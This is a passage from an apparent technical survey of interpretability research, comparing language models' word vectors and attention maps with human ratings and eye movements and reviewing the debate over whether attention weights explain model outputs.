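Kozlowski and colleagues, who placed words on scales between opposites, also tested whether the scales overlap in models as they do for people. For example, people tend to describe the same things as soft and kind. For each pair of the 28 scales, the researchers computed one correlation from survey ratings of 301 words and another from the same words' positions in the static vectors of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The two sets of correlations correlated at 0.82.

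The figure of 0.82 depends partly on which end of each scale counts as positive. Suppose three scales have correlations of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 with one another in the survey and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.25 in the model. The two sets correlate at −0.5, so the model gets the strength of the links wrong. Reversing the third scale changes the sign of the last two values in each set, which raises the correlation to 1.00. The 0.82 is therefore good evidence that the model connects the right ends of the scales, such as *soft* with *kind*, but weaker evidence that it matches how strongly people connect them.

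Kozlowski and colleagues also looked for a few dimensions underlying the 28 scales. Three dimensions accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation across the scales in the models, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. In psychological surveys since the 1950s, the main dimensions have been good against bad, strong against weak, and active against passive. The models' first dimension was clearly good against bad, and their third was roughly active against passive. Their second ran from *plain* to *spicy* and had more to do with vividness than strength. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

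### Categories and typical members

A model may group words into categories as people do without ranking them as people do by how well they fit each category. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested for both kinds of match in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They compared vectors from more than 40 models with data from three psychology studies of the 1970s, in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted categories such as furniture or birds.

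To test the categories, the researchers used k-means, which sorts vectors into a set number of groups around central points, and measured how well the groups matched the human categories, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Static vectors averaged about 0.45, and the best contextual layers about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and equalled or beat models a hundred times its size. Size made no consistent difference in English, but larger models did better when the researchers translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. They suggest that the small models had learned from too little text in those languages.

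Shani and colleagues correlated people's typicality ratings with the cosine between each item and its category's name, such as *robin* and *bird*. With static vectors, the correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most generative models. Cosines from the layers that best separated the categories correlated even less with the ratings than cosines from the static vectors did.

The cosine with the category name is only one way to look for typicality. A robin may be a typical bird because of its size, song and flight, but the cosine also reflects everything else in the two vectors. Semantic projection, which Grand and colleagues used to order animals by size, shows that a model's vectors can contain a human-like ordering that a plain cosine misses. The models may therefore still contain information about typicality, even though the low correlations show that it does not dominate the distances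 between these vectors.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress meaning more efficiently than people, who keep more of its nuance. Their measure of efficiency, for which lower is better, is

L = I(X; C) + β · D

The first term is the number of bits an item's group provides about the item's identity. Eight items in two groups of four give 1 bit, because knowing the group narrows eight possibilities to four. D is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group, and β sets the weight given to D. The models' groups had a lower L than the human categories.

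This comparison favours the models. The human categories have no vectors, so the distances in D have to come from a model's embeddings. K-means looks for groups that make these distances small, which the people who judged the categories were not trying to do. The models' groups would probably have a lower D even if people organised meaning more efficiently in their own minds, so the result does not show that people preserve nuance that models discard.

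### Relations between words

The vectors of older models matched people's judgements only modestly on relational similarity, a harder kind of similarity. *Finger* and *hand* are related in the same way as *leaf* and *tree*, although the words in one pair are not much like those in the other. In *Predicting Human Judgments of Relational Similarity*, Snefjella, Ichien and colleagues (2022) represented each relation by subtracting one word's vector from the other's. They then compared the cosines between pairs of these differences with people's ratings of how similar the relations were.

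The best layer of GPT-2 correlated with the ratings at 0.34, BERT's at 0.27 and RoBERTa's at 0.22. A psychological model called BART, which learns to recognise relations such as part and whole, reached 0.46. Snefjella and colleagues take this as evidence that people represent relations separately from the things they connect. But BART had learned its relations from examples in the same collection of word pairs used for the test, while the language models had no comparable training. The difference may reflect what BART was trained on as much as how it represents relations.

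### Words tied to the senses and movement

Researchers cannot extract internal vectors from closed models such as GPT-4, so they prompt these models for ratings instead. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales covered properties such as pleasantness, size and concreteness. Six covered how much people experience a thing through each sense, including sensation inside the body, and five covered how much they experience it through actions of the legs, hands, mouth, torso or head. The instructions followed those given to people in two earlier surveys.

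Xu and colleagues compared how closely each model agreed with individual people to how closely two people agreed with each other. On all seven general scales, they found no sign that GPT-4 agreed with a person less than another person did. The same was true on four of the six sense scales and two of the five movement scales. For the other three models, it was true in 9 of the 21 comparisons on the general scales (three models on seven scales each) and in none on the sense or movement scales.

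This standard is lenient, because a model whose ratings resemble a group average will usually agree with individuals better than those individuals agree with one another, so falling short of it is good evidence of a mismatch. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the high scores on the general scales. Both surveys are public, so a model that had memorised them should also have done well on movement.

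The decline from general properties to the senses and then to movement is less regular than the overall finding suggests. All four models had difficulty with movement, but difficulty with the senses depended on the model. Xu and colleagues used RSA to compare how models and people arrange words within each group of scales. For the two GPT models, the average correlation was about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the general scales, and about 0.21 lower for movement. For the Google models, it was 0.21 to 0.24 lower for both the senses and movement.

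GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales closely linked to vision, and the strength of that link explained 70% of the variation in its improvement. For Gemini's improvement over PaLM, the figure was 26%. Training on images may well have helped, but the newer models also differed in other ways, and Xu and colleagues present this part of their study as a pilot.

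Newer models also agree unevenly with people. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared how 20 people and five models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, rated 766 words on ten properties. Larger models' ratings were closer to people's overall, though not equally on every property. With only five models, the study cannot separate the effect of size from that of other improvements.

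Models that agree with people on ratings may still differ from them in what they write when they aren't given a scale. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), 21 models listed properties of abstract concepts, as people had done in two earlier experiments. The study found a large, consistent gap between models and people in how they tied these concepts to experience. It also found evidence that two Gemma 3 models contain features related to the senses and movement, internal states and social life. A model may therefore represent such properties but not use them as people do when describing a concept.

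### Why a model's vectors and answers can disagree

Cosine similarity weights every entry of a vector equally in every comparison, but a prompted model can give more weight to the information relevant to the question. Suppose one entry records what kind of thing a word refers to and another records its association with cats. The vectors are (2, 1) for *cat*, (2, 0) for *rat* and (0, 1) for *meow*. *Cat* has a cosine of 0.89 with *rat* and 0.45 with *meow*. If a question about sounds led later layers to triple the second entry, the cosines would become 0.55 and 0.83, and the model could answer *meow* using information that was already in the original vectors.

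A prompted model also processes the words together and can use all its layers, whereas the researcher's cosine compares vectors taken from one layer, with each word processed separately. Some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, can also write out long reasoning before they answer. Linhardt and colleagues tested two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The models' vectors scored only 0.64 and 0.71, but the larger model's answers scored 0.80. The researchers suggest that a model that can work out an answer in many steps has less need for vectors that make the answer easy to read. Both models were also built on versions of Qwen specialised in mathematics, which may have lowered their vector scores.

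Small models often have vectors that match human judgements well but give answers that match them poorly. To answer correctly, a model has to interpret the request, keep to the format and avoid favouring the first option. After instruction tuning, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters scored 0.80 with its vectors but 0.44 with its answers, so a researcher who only prompted it would conclude that it had learned almost nothing about which words are alike.

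Cosines and prompted answers therefore support different claims. If cosines match human judgements, the model's vectors are arranged in a way that resembles human similarity, at least for the words and layer in the test. The match may still depend heavily on one property, as it partly did on concreteness for German nouns, and the model might not use the arrangement when it produces text. If prompted ratings match, the model can predict or reproduce what people say about words, whether or not its own vectors have the same structure. Xu and colleagues, for example, prompted for emotional arousal by asking how arousing "human beings think each word is".

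Researchers sometimes build vectors from a model's answers, and these are easy to confuse with the vectors inside the model. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes work by Du and colleagues, who collected odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision. They derived a space with 66 dimensions from each set of choices. Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal, and the models' spaces closely resembled the human one. But these spaces summarise the models' choices, and the models' internal vectors could be arranged quite differently. The same limit applies to the figurative-language study by Bollepally and colleagues, which used RSA on ratings.

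Kozlowski and colleagues changed a model's vectors to move words along their scales, then observed the model's answers. This showed that the answers depend on the human-like arrangement of the vectors, which neither a high cosine correlation nor a good set of ratings could have shown. The experiment requires access to a model's internal vectors, which the companies behind the strongest models do not give to outside researchers.

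## Drawing an attention map and comparing it with human reading

Drawing an attention map takes a few lines of code, but the result depends on which heads the researcher picks, how they treat words split into several tokens, and what they do about the first token, which often receives most of the attention.

### From saved weights to a picture

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the text and save the table of attention weights from every head in every layer.
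2. Choose one head, or average several.
3. Merge the rows and columns of words that the model split into pieces.
4. Draw the table as a grid, with a darker cell for a larger weight.

The first step may require a change of settings, because the fastest attention programs compute the table in small blocks and discard each block after use, so the full table is never stored. For a text of 10,000 tokens, one head's table has 100 million entries. Qwen2-7B has 28 heads in each of 28 layers, so saving all 784 tables would take about 157 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, compared attention with readers' eye movements and used a slower setting called "eager", which computes each table in full. Apart from rounding, the model's output is the same with either setting.

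Averaging over heads gives a single readable map but can hide what individual heads do. If one of 28 heads gives a word a weight of 0.90 and the others give it 0.02 each, the average is about 0.05. An average can also show a pattern that no head has. If one head attends only to the previous word and another only to the first word, their average shows attention split evenly between the two words. Wu and colleagues kept the heads separate because different heads may encode different relations between words.

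Using a single head avoids these problems but requires a rule for choosing it. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared models' attention to images with where people looked. For each of its transformer models, it chose the best-matching of 32 heads by five-fold cross-validation, and the same head matched best in all five folds. If the same data were used to choose the head and to score it, the best of 32 scores would be too high, for the same reason as when choosing the best of many layers.

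The third step is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose a model splits *chicken* into *chick* and *en*, and one head has these illustrative weights:

| Position being updated | The | chick | en | slept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| chick | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| en | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| slept | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Wu and colleagues add the columns of a split word's pieces and average their rows. The weight from *slept* to *chicken* is then 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70. The row for *chicken* becomes the average of (0.70, 0.30) and (0.20, 0.80), which is (0.45, 0.55). Every row still adds up to 1. However, adding columns tends to give more attention to words with more pieces, which are often long or rare. People also spend longer on such words, so this matters for comparisons with human reading.

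### Attention sinks

In many maps, the first column is by far the darkest, whatever the first word is. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little relevant meaning.

The softmax makes sinks likely because each row of weights must add up to 1. A head that links verbs to their subjects must still distribute all its weight when there is no verb to link. If most of that weight falls on a token whose value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The first token suits this role in a left-to-right model because every later position can attend to it.

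This reasoning explains why a sink might be useful, but not how a model produces one. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) connected sinks with a few extreme entries in a token's vector. They studied models that process images together with text, and found that some image patches received high attention whatever word the model was processing. For example, the same irrelevant patches stood out for *knife* and for *cup*. The vectors of these patches had extreme values in the same dimensions as the vector of the start-of-text token, a well-known sink. Although the patches had high attention weights, removing them barely affected the models' answers.

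*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) explains the mechanism in GPT-2. Each head adds a fixed vector, the query bias, to every query. The dot product of this bias with a token's key raises or lowers that token's score by the same amount for every position that attends to it. The amount is exceptionally large for the first position because the first layer's feed-forward network turns the signal for "position 1" into a vector with a few extreme entries, and the biases and key matrices of later layers weight those entries heavily.

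A moderate increase in a token's score is enough to create a sink. Suppose that, for the last of 40 tokens, all 40 attention scores are equal, so each weight is 0.025. Adding 4 to the first token's score makes its weight e⁴ ≈ 55 times each of the others, which raises it to 0.58.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested their account by altering GPT-2 and running it on 300 texts of 40 tokens. They measured the average attention weight on the first position in layers 4 to 11, counting only attention from the second half of each text. If attention were spread evenly, this average would be about 0.03.

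| Change to the model | Average weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| none | 0.563 |
| first token's own embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| first position signal replaced by the second | 0.017 |
| query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| all feed-forward steps skipped | 0.283 |
| key-matrix weights for the three extreme entries set to zero | 0.367 |
| key-matrix weights for three random entries set to zero | 0.563 |

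Erasing the first token's identity made almost no difference, but changing its position signal nearly eliminated the sink. A dark column for the opening word is therefore not evidence that the word matters. The query bias is only part of the cause, since 45% of the weight remained without it. The result for the feed-forward steps is harder to interpret, because skipping them all disrupts everything else the model does.

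The explanation cannot apply to every model. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks also develop in many architectures without a query bias and in some models without explicit position signals. Different architectures must therefore produce sinks in different ways, and researchers have not settled why training leads to them so often.

A common remedy is to drop the first token from the map and rescale the rest. For a row with the weights 0.80, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, dropping the first and dividing the others by their total, 0.20, gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. This makes the pattern among the other words visible, but a row with the weights 0.98, 0.010, 0.006 and 0.004 gives the same result, even though that head gave the three words almost no weight. A rescaled map should therefore be reported along with the amount of weight removed, which can be large. When Wu and colleagues corrected for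 the sink in a DeepSeek model, the average weight on the first word fell from 0.791 to 0.146. An even spread over a ten-word sentence would give about 0.2.

### Weighting by the value vectors

Dropping the first token deals with only one sink and takes all the other weights at face value. A more general correction multiplies each weight by the length of the value vector it applies to:

contribution of token j to position i = αᵢⱼ ‖vⱼ‖

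Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and vⱼ is the value vector. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 contributes 0.2, more than twice as much with a ninth of the attention. A sink can therefore dominate a map but have little effect on the sum that the head computes.

The head's output matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others, so it is better to measure the value vector's length after applying that matrix. Even then, the length leaves out direction, so a value-weighted map would show two contributions of length 0.2 as important even if they point in opposite directions and cancel. A long contribution may also have little effect on the output if later layers don't use it.

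### Tracing attention through the layers

Value weighting corrects the map of one layer, but in later layers each position's vector already contains information from other tokens. In 2020, Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout, which combines the maps of all the layers to estimate how much each input token contributes to each final vector.

Rollout first averages the heads in each layer. It then averages the result with the identity matrix (1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere) to represent the residual stream, which carries each vector forward. Finally, it multiplies the matrices of successive layers.

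Suppose a model has two tokens and two layers. In both layers, token 1 attends only to itself, and token 2 gives 0.8 to token 1 and 0.2 to itself. Averaging with the identity turns the row for token 2 into (0.4, 0.6). Its final vector can draw on token 1 by two routes, directly in the second layer or through what token 2 took from token 1 in the first:

- from token 1: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64
- from token 2: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

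The averaging step assumes that attention and the residual stream always contribute equally. Without this step, the same weights would give 0.96 and 0.04. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward steps, and it averages the heads together, which hides differences between them. It gives the same map whichever feature of the output a researcher wants to explain.

In deep left-to-right models, rollout can also exaggerate the importance of the first token. With 12 layers like those in the example, token 2's share would fall to 0.6¹², or about 0.002, and the first token would get the rest.

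Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes, so a route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the two-layer example, the two routes from token 1 can carry 0.4 each, or 0.8 in total, and the single route from token 2 can carry 0.6. Flow shrinks less with depth than rollout's products do, but like rollout, it leaves out the values and feed-forward steps.

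### Matching a map to what people look at or mark

An eye-tracker records a reader's fixations (pauses on a word) and saccades (jumps between fixations). Researchers compare these records with a model's attention in two ways.

The first method compares individual words. For each word, the researcher totals the time people spent reading it and, separately, the attention it received from all positions, which is the sum of its column in the map. The researcher then correlates the two lists of totals. This can put left-to-right models at a disadvantage, because more positions can attend to early words than to late ones. If every row of a ten-word map spread its weight evenly over the words it could attend to, the first word would receive 29% of all the attention and the last word 1%. In a model that uses context on both sides, each word would receive 10%.

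The second method compares pairs of words. Readers sometimes jump back to an earlier word, and these jumps are called regressive saccades. The researcher counts the jumps from each word to each earlier one and tries to predict the counts from the attention weights between the same two words. This method suits left-to-right models better because their attention also runs from later words to earlier ones.

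Researchers can ask people to mark a rationale, meaning the words that justify an answer, instead of tracking their eyes. For a positive film review, someone might mark *wonderful acting*. Researchers usually then take the words with the most attention and measure their overlap with the marked ones. If people marked four words and three of them are among the model's top five by attention, the precision is 3/5 and the recall is 3/4. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 0.67.

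A rationale is a deliberate judgement about what matters, so it is closer to an explanation than gaze is. But people may mark one sufficient phrase and ignore others that also support the answer. An attention map that highlights one of the unmarked phrases would score lower, even if the model used that phrase.

### How well attention matches gaze

Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022), in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, used eye-tracking data from 12 native English speakers. They compared total fixation times with attention in BERT, RoBERTa and T5, leaving out the first and last token of every sentence. They also tested E-Z Reader, a psychological model of eye movements in reading, and a simple measure of how rare each word is. For 48 sentences that people read both normally and while looking for a particular relation, such as who founded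 a company, the correlations with gaze were:

| Compared with gaze | Normal reading | Reading for a relation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, last layer averaged over heads | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| RoBERTa, last layer averaged over heads | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| T5, last layer averaged over heads | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| T5, attention flow | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.69 | 0.62 |
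| E-Z Reader | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| word rarity | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The choice of map mattered more than the choice of model. Averaged last-layer attention hardly matched gaze, while the correlation between BERT's attention flow and gaze came close to 0.72, the correlation between people's own fixation times in the two tasks. Even the best last-layer head for each sentence generally matched gaze less well than flow did. Training BERT further on the reading task made no significant difference.

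Word rarity, which ignores the rest of the sentence, matched gaze more closely than attention flow in RoBERTa and T5 did. On film reviews, rarity and E-Z Reader both beat every transformer. Within single word classes in the reviews, attention flow correlated only weakly with gaze (0.12 for proper nouns and 0.16 for both nouns and verbs). Much of the overall match may therefore come from separating nouns and verbs from short words such as *of*, which readers often skip.

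In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to newer models. They tracked the eye movements of 24 people who read pairs of answers to the same prompt and chose the better one. For each model, they averaged attention over heads, dropped special tokens and added up the attention on the pieces of split words. BERT and RoBERTa matched gaze better than left-to-right models such as Llama and Mistral, and model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 generally did better before instruction tuning than after.

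Lopez-Cardona and colleagues suggest that BERT and RoBERTa did better because using context on both sides is more like human reading. Another possible explanation is that early words have a built-in advantage in left-to-right models. Correcting for this advantage would help decide between the two explanations. They also reported each model's best layer without choosing it on separate data, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

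Studies of regressive saccades have reached a different conclusion about size. In *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing in the human brain* (2025), Gao, Ma and colleagues used data from about 50 people who read five science articles one sentence at a time. They used the weights of all the heads in a layer to predict the number of saccades between 7,388 pairs of words. The predictions improved as LLaMA models grew from 7 to 65 billion parameters, but instruction tuning made no difference. An earlier study, *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023), also found that size helped, but that instruction tuning reduced the resemblance to human reading.

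The improvement may be partly because larger models attend less to the first word, the previous word or the word itself. Gao and colleagues call these patterns trivial, and found no similar ones in people's eye movements. But larger models also have more layers and heads. The smallest LLaMA has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and the largest has 80 layers with 64 heads each. Since Gao and colleagues compared each model's best layer, some of the gain may come from having more layers to pick from and more heads to combine.

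Wu and colleagues used the same eye-tracking data but chose the layer on one set of articles and scored it on another. They compared three models trained mainly on text with versions that had also learned from images, and gave both versions only text as input. The image-trained versions of Qwen2 and DeepSeek predicted regressive saccades modestly but reliably better (p = 0.007 and p = 0.002), while a third pair showed no clear difference (p = 0.17). Learning from images may have made attention more like human reading, but the image-trained versions also had more training overall, about 1.4 trillion extra text and image tokens for Qwen2. A fair test would give the text-only model as much extra text.

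The effect of model size also depends on what researchers extract from the model. *Eyettention II* used features that language models computed for each text to predict where people look and for how long, and the smallest transformers, BERT and RoBERTa, gave the best predictions. These features were representations of words, not attention weights, so the result does not contradict Gao and colleagues. But it is a reason not to conclude that larger models match human reading better in general.

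### Why gaze is not a judgement of meaning

A person who rates *cup* and *mug* as similar is judging their meaning, but a reader may look at *photosynthesis* for half a second because the word is long, rare or unexpected. *Through the Looking Glass* (Velichkovsky, Mukhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on gaze and describes it as the result of several interacting processes, "not a direct measurement of meaning itself". The review cites work by Frank in which some apparent effects of semantic similarity on reading disappeared once the analysis controlled for how predictable each word was.

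More evidence links gaze to properties of individual words. In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) predicted reading times in five languages from the vectors in each layer of a language model. Early layers best predicted measures such as the length of the first fixation. The researchers take this as a sign that these measures reflect simple lexical or structural information. Surprisal, a single number that is higher the less probable a word is in its context, predicted total reading time better than the vectors did.

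Word length alone can make attention appear to match gaze. In the data of Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, it correlated at 0.43 with total reading time and 0.46 with the number of fixations. Long words often have several pieces, and adding up the attention to those pieces tends to give long words more attention too. Suppose that word length also correlates at 0.50 with attention, and that attention correlates at 0.30 with total reading time. The partial correlation, controlling for length, is then

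(0.30 − 0.43 × 0.50) / √((1 − 0.43²)(1 − 0.50²)) = 0.11

Word length would account for nearly two thirds of the apparent match. Word frequency and predictability can also inflate the match, so a study should report how much attention improves a prediction of human reading that already uses all three.

Even a match that survives these controls would show only that the map is plausible, meaning that the model's attention weights fall where people look. The map could still be unfaithful to how the model reached its output.

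Researchers can also train a model's attention to match human gaze. Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, trained a small language model to make its last-layer attention resemble the gaze of programmers reading code. On three datasets, its predictions correlated better with gaze than those of an earlier method. The model is useful for predicting where programmers will look, but the resemblance results directly from training and does not show which parts of the code determine the model's output.

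A map that matches human gaze poorly can still be faithful to the model. The large weights on the first token, known as an attention sink, have no equivalent in human reading, but they are a real part of the model's computation. Brandl and colleagues found that importance scores can resemble human gaze less closely and still be better at identifying useful words. They gave a trained BERT model the words of a sentence a few at a time, in order of importance, to see how quickly it reached the right answer. Importance scores from two much simpler networks worked better than attention flow from any of the transformers, although those scores matched human gaze less well.

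## Testing whether attention weights explain an output

Researchers test whether an attention map is faithful by changing the attention weights or the text and measuring how much the model's output changes. Most of these tests came out of the dispute that began in 2019. That dispute mainly concerned small classifiers built on recurrent networks, so its results do not carry over directly to large transformers.

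### The models in dispute

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a running state as it goes. The typical model in the dispute, a BiLSTM, reads the text in both directions, so its state at each word can reflect all the other words. A single attention layer then gives each state hₜ a weight αₜ, and the classifier computes its output from the weighted sum:

ŷ = σ(θ · Σ αₜhₜ)

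Here θ is a learned vector and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The weights add up to 1, as in a transformer, but each text has only one row of them, so drawing the map doesn't require choosing a head or a layer.

### Agreement with gradients and deleted words

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain an output, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance. They used two such measures:

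- The gradient measures how fast the output changes when the word's input changes slightly. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed while calculating it.
- The leave-one-out effect is the change in the output when the word is missing from the text.

For each text, they ranked the words by attention and by each measure, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. The table gives the average τ for some of their tasks. Where a task has two numbers, there is one for each class.

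| Task | Average words per text | BiLSTM: gradients | BiLSTM: leave-one-out | Averaging model: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment of film-review sentences | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| sentiment of whole film reviews | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| newsgroup posts, baseball or hockey | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| news articles, world or business | 36 | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
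| hospital notes, diabetes or not | 1,858 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| questions about CNN articles | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.40 means the two rankings put 70% of the word pairs in the same order. A τ of 0.08 means 54%, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

The averaging model has no recurrent part, so each state depends on one word alone. That word can affect the output only through its own position, so its gradient contains αₜ as a factor. High agreement between gradients and attention weights is therefore almost guaranteed. In the BiLSTM, a word also influences the states at other positions. Its gradient includes all of these effects on the output, but the attention weight reflects only the effect through the word's own position.

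### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace's second test checked whether different attention weights would have changed the prediction. In one example, a film review included the words "what a waste of time". The model gave it a strongly negative score of 0.01, and its attention map highlighted *waste*. They then found a very different set of weights that highlighted *was* and left the score at 0.01. A reader shown the second map would have concluded that *was* had produced the score.

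They searched for such weights separately for each text, keeping the model's states fixed. The search looked for weights as far as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the distance between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that put all their weight on different words. Swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 between two words gives 0.37. For many texts, the search found weights whose distance from the originals was close to the maximum.

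They also randomly shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times. For the film review, the median change in the output was 0.006. The change was also small for many other texts, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes. In these notes, a few words are strong evidence of diabetes, and moving attention away from those words changed the output.

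Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain why the output can be so stable. Before σ turns it into a probability, the classifier's score is a weighted average of the scores that the individual states would get on their own:

score = Σ αₜ(θ · hₜ)

Suppose a BiLSTM has spread negative sentiment across its states for *what*, *a* and *waste*, so that each state on its own would score −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7 respectively. Any attention weights would then give a score between −4.5 and −4.7, and so an output of about 0.01. If each state instead carried information only about its own word, the scores might be 0, 0 and −5.75. An attention weight of 0.8 on *waste* would then give an output of 0.01, but a weight of 0.1 would give 0.36.

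In the ordinary BiLSTM, Tutek and Šnajder found that most of the states in an example sentence would each produce nearly the final prediction on their own. They then changed the training to keep each state close to the vector of its own word. On whole film reviews, this lowered the model's F1 score from 88.3 to 87.1, but shuffling the attention weights lowered it by 43.3 points instead of 13.4. The stability of predictions under shuffling therefore depends on how much the recurrent network mixes the words before the attention step. They regard the greater sensitivity as a gain in faithfulness. It does rule out more alternative maps, but they define a faithful map partly by whether it covers the words a human reader would consider relevant, which is a test of plausibility.

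### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) makes two objections to the search for other attention weights. The first is that a model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned jointly with all its others. Replacing the weights for one text does not produce a rival model, because no trained model has been shown to generate those weights, let alone suitable weights for every other text.

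Their second objection is that attention may provide an explanation, even if it isn't the only one. A review of 179 words has 179 weights, but the classifier reduces them to a single number. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 and to give a particular output still leaves 177 of them free to vary, as long as every weight stays positive, so a search can be expected to find alternatives.

They then proposed tests of their own. The simplest is to train the same model with every weight fixed at the same value, to see whether it needs attention at all. They report these F1 scores:

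| Task | Learned attention | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| anaemia, acute or chronic | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| whole film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| news articles | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| newsgroup posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the last two tasks, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This removed the newsgroup posts, which had produced Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since attention helped almost as little on the film-review sentences, which they kept as a borderline case.

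They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention maps vary from this alone. The maps stayed much the same on film-review sentences but varied a good deal on notes about patients without diabetes, so finding another map for those notes is less impressive.

To build a real rival, they trained a second model to imitate the first model's predictions while using different attention weights. For each text, training minimised

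loss = TVD(ŷ_rival, ŷ_original) − λ · KL(α_rival ‖ α_original)

TVD is the difference between the two predictions, KL measures how far apart the two sets of weights are, and λ sets how strongly training pushes the weights apart. The results support both sides. On whole film reviews, a rival model with a divergence of 0.615 from the original weights had an F1 score of 0.905. On the diabetes task, a rival with a divergence of 0.409 matched the original score of 0.775, but one with a divergence of 0.646 scored 0.690, below the model with uniform weights. At the same TVD, the rivals' weights generally differed less from the originals than the weights Jain and Wallace had found one text at a time.

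Their last test asked whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a simple classifier that processes each word without context, and made it combine the words using weights from another source. The last row, from their separate results for the rivals, shows how well the rivals themselves had performed:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Whole film reviews |
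|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| rival BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| *the rival BiLSTM's own F1 score* | *0.690* | *0.938* | *0.815* | *0.905* |

The original weights performed better than those the simple classifier learned, so they are far from arbitrary. The rival models' weights performed much worse, except on the anaemia dataset, where they were closer to the originals.

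This is good evidence that ordinary attention tends to pick out words useful for the task, but weaker evidence that the map explains the BiLSTM's output. The rival model for whole film reviews classified them as well as the original model did, so its weights worked with its own hidden states. Those weights may have failed in the simple classifier because the rival model had moved information about the important words to other positions, which a classifier without context cannot do.

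Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, provide some support for this reading. They grouped states from many texts by attention rank, with the most attended states in one group, the second most attended in the next, and so on. They then estimated how much information each group held about the model's output. In BiLSTMs with additive attention, the type used in most of these experiments, groups with more attention held more information, with an average τ of 0.92. In rivals trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, τ was only 0.02 to 0.09 lower, so both the original and the rival attended to states that were informative within their own networks. Averaged over all the networks they tested, τ was 0.80 for additive attention but 0.45 for the scaled dot-product attention that transformers use. The method compares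 groups of states across a whole test set, so it can't validate the map for a single text, and it doesn't trace the information back to the input words.

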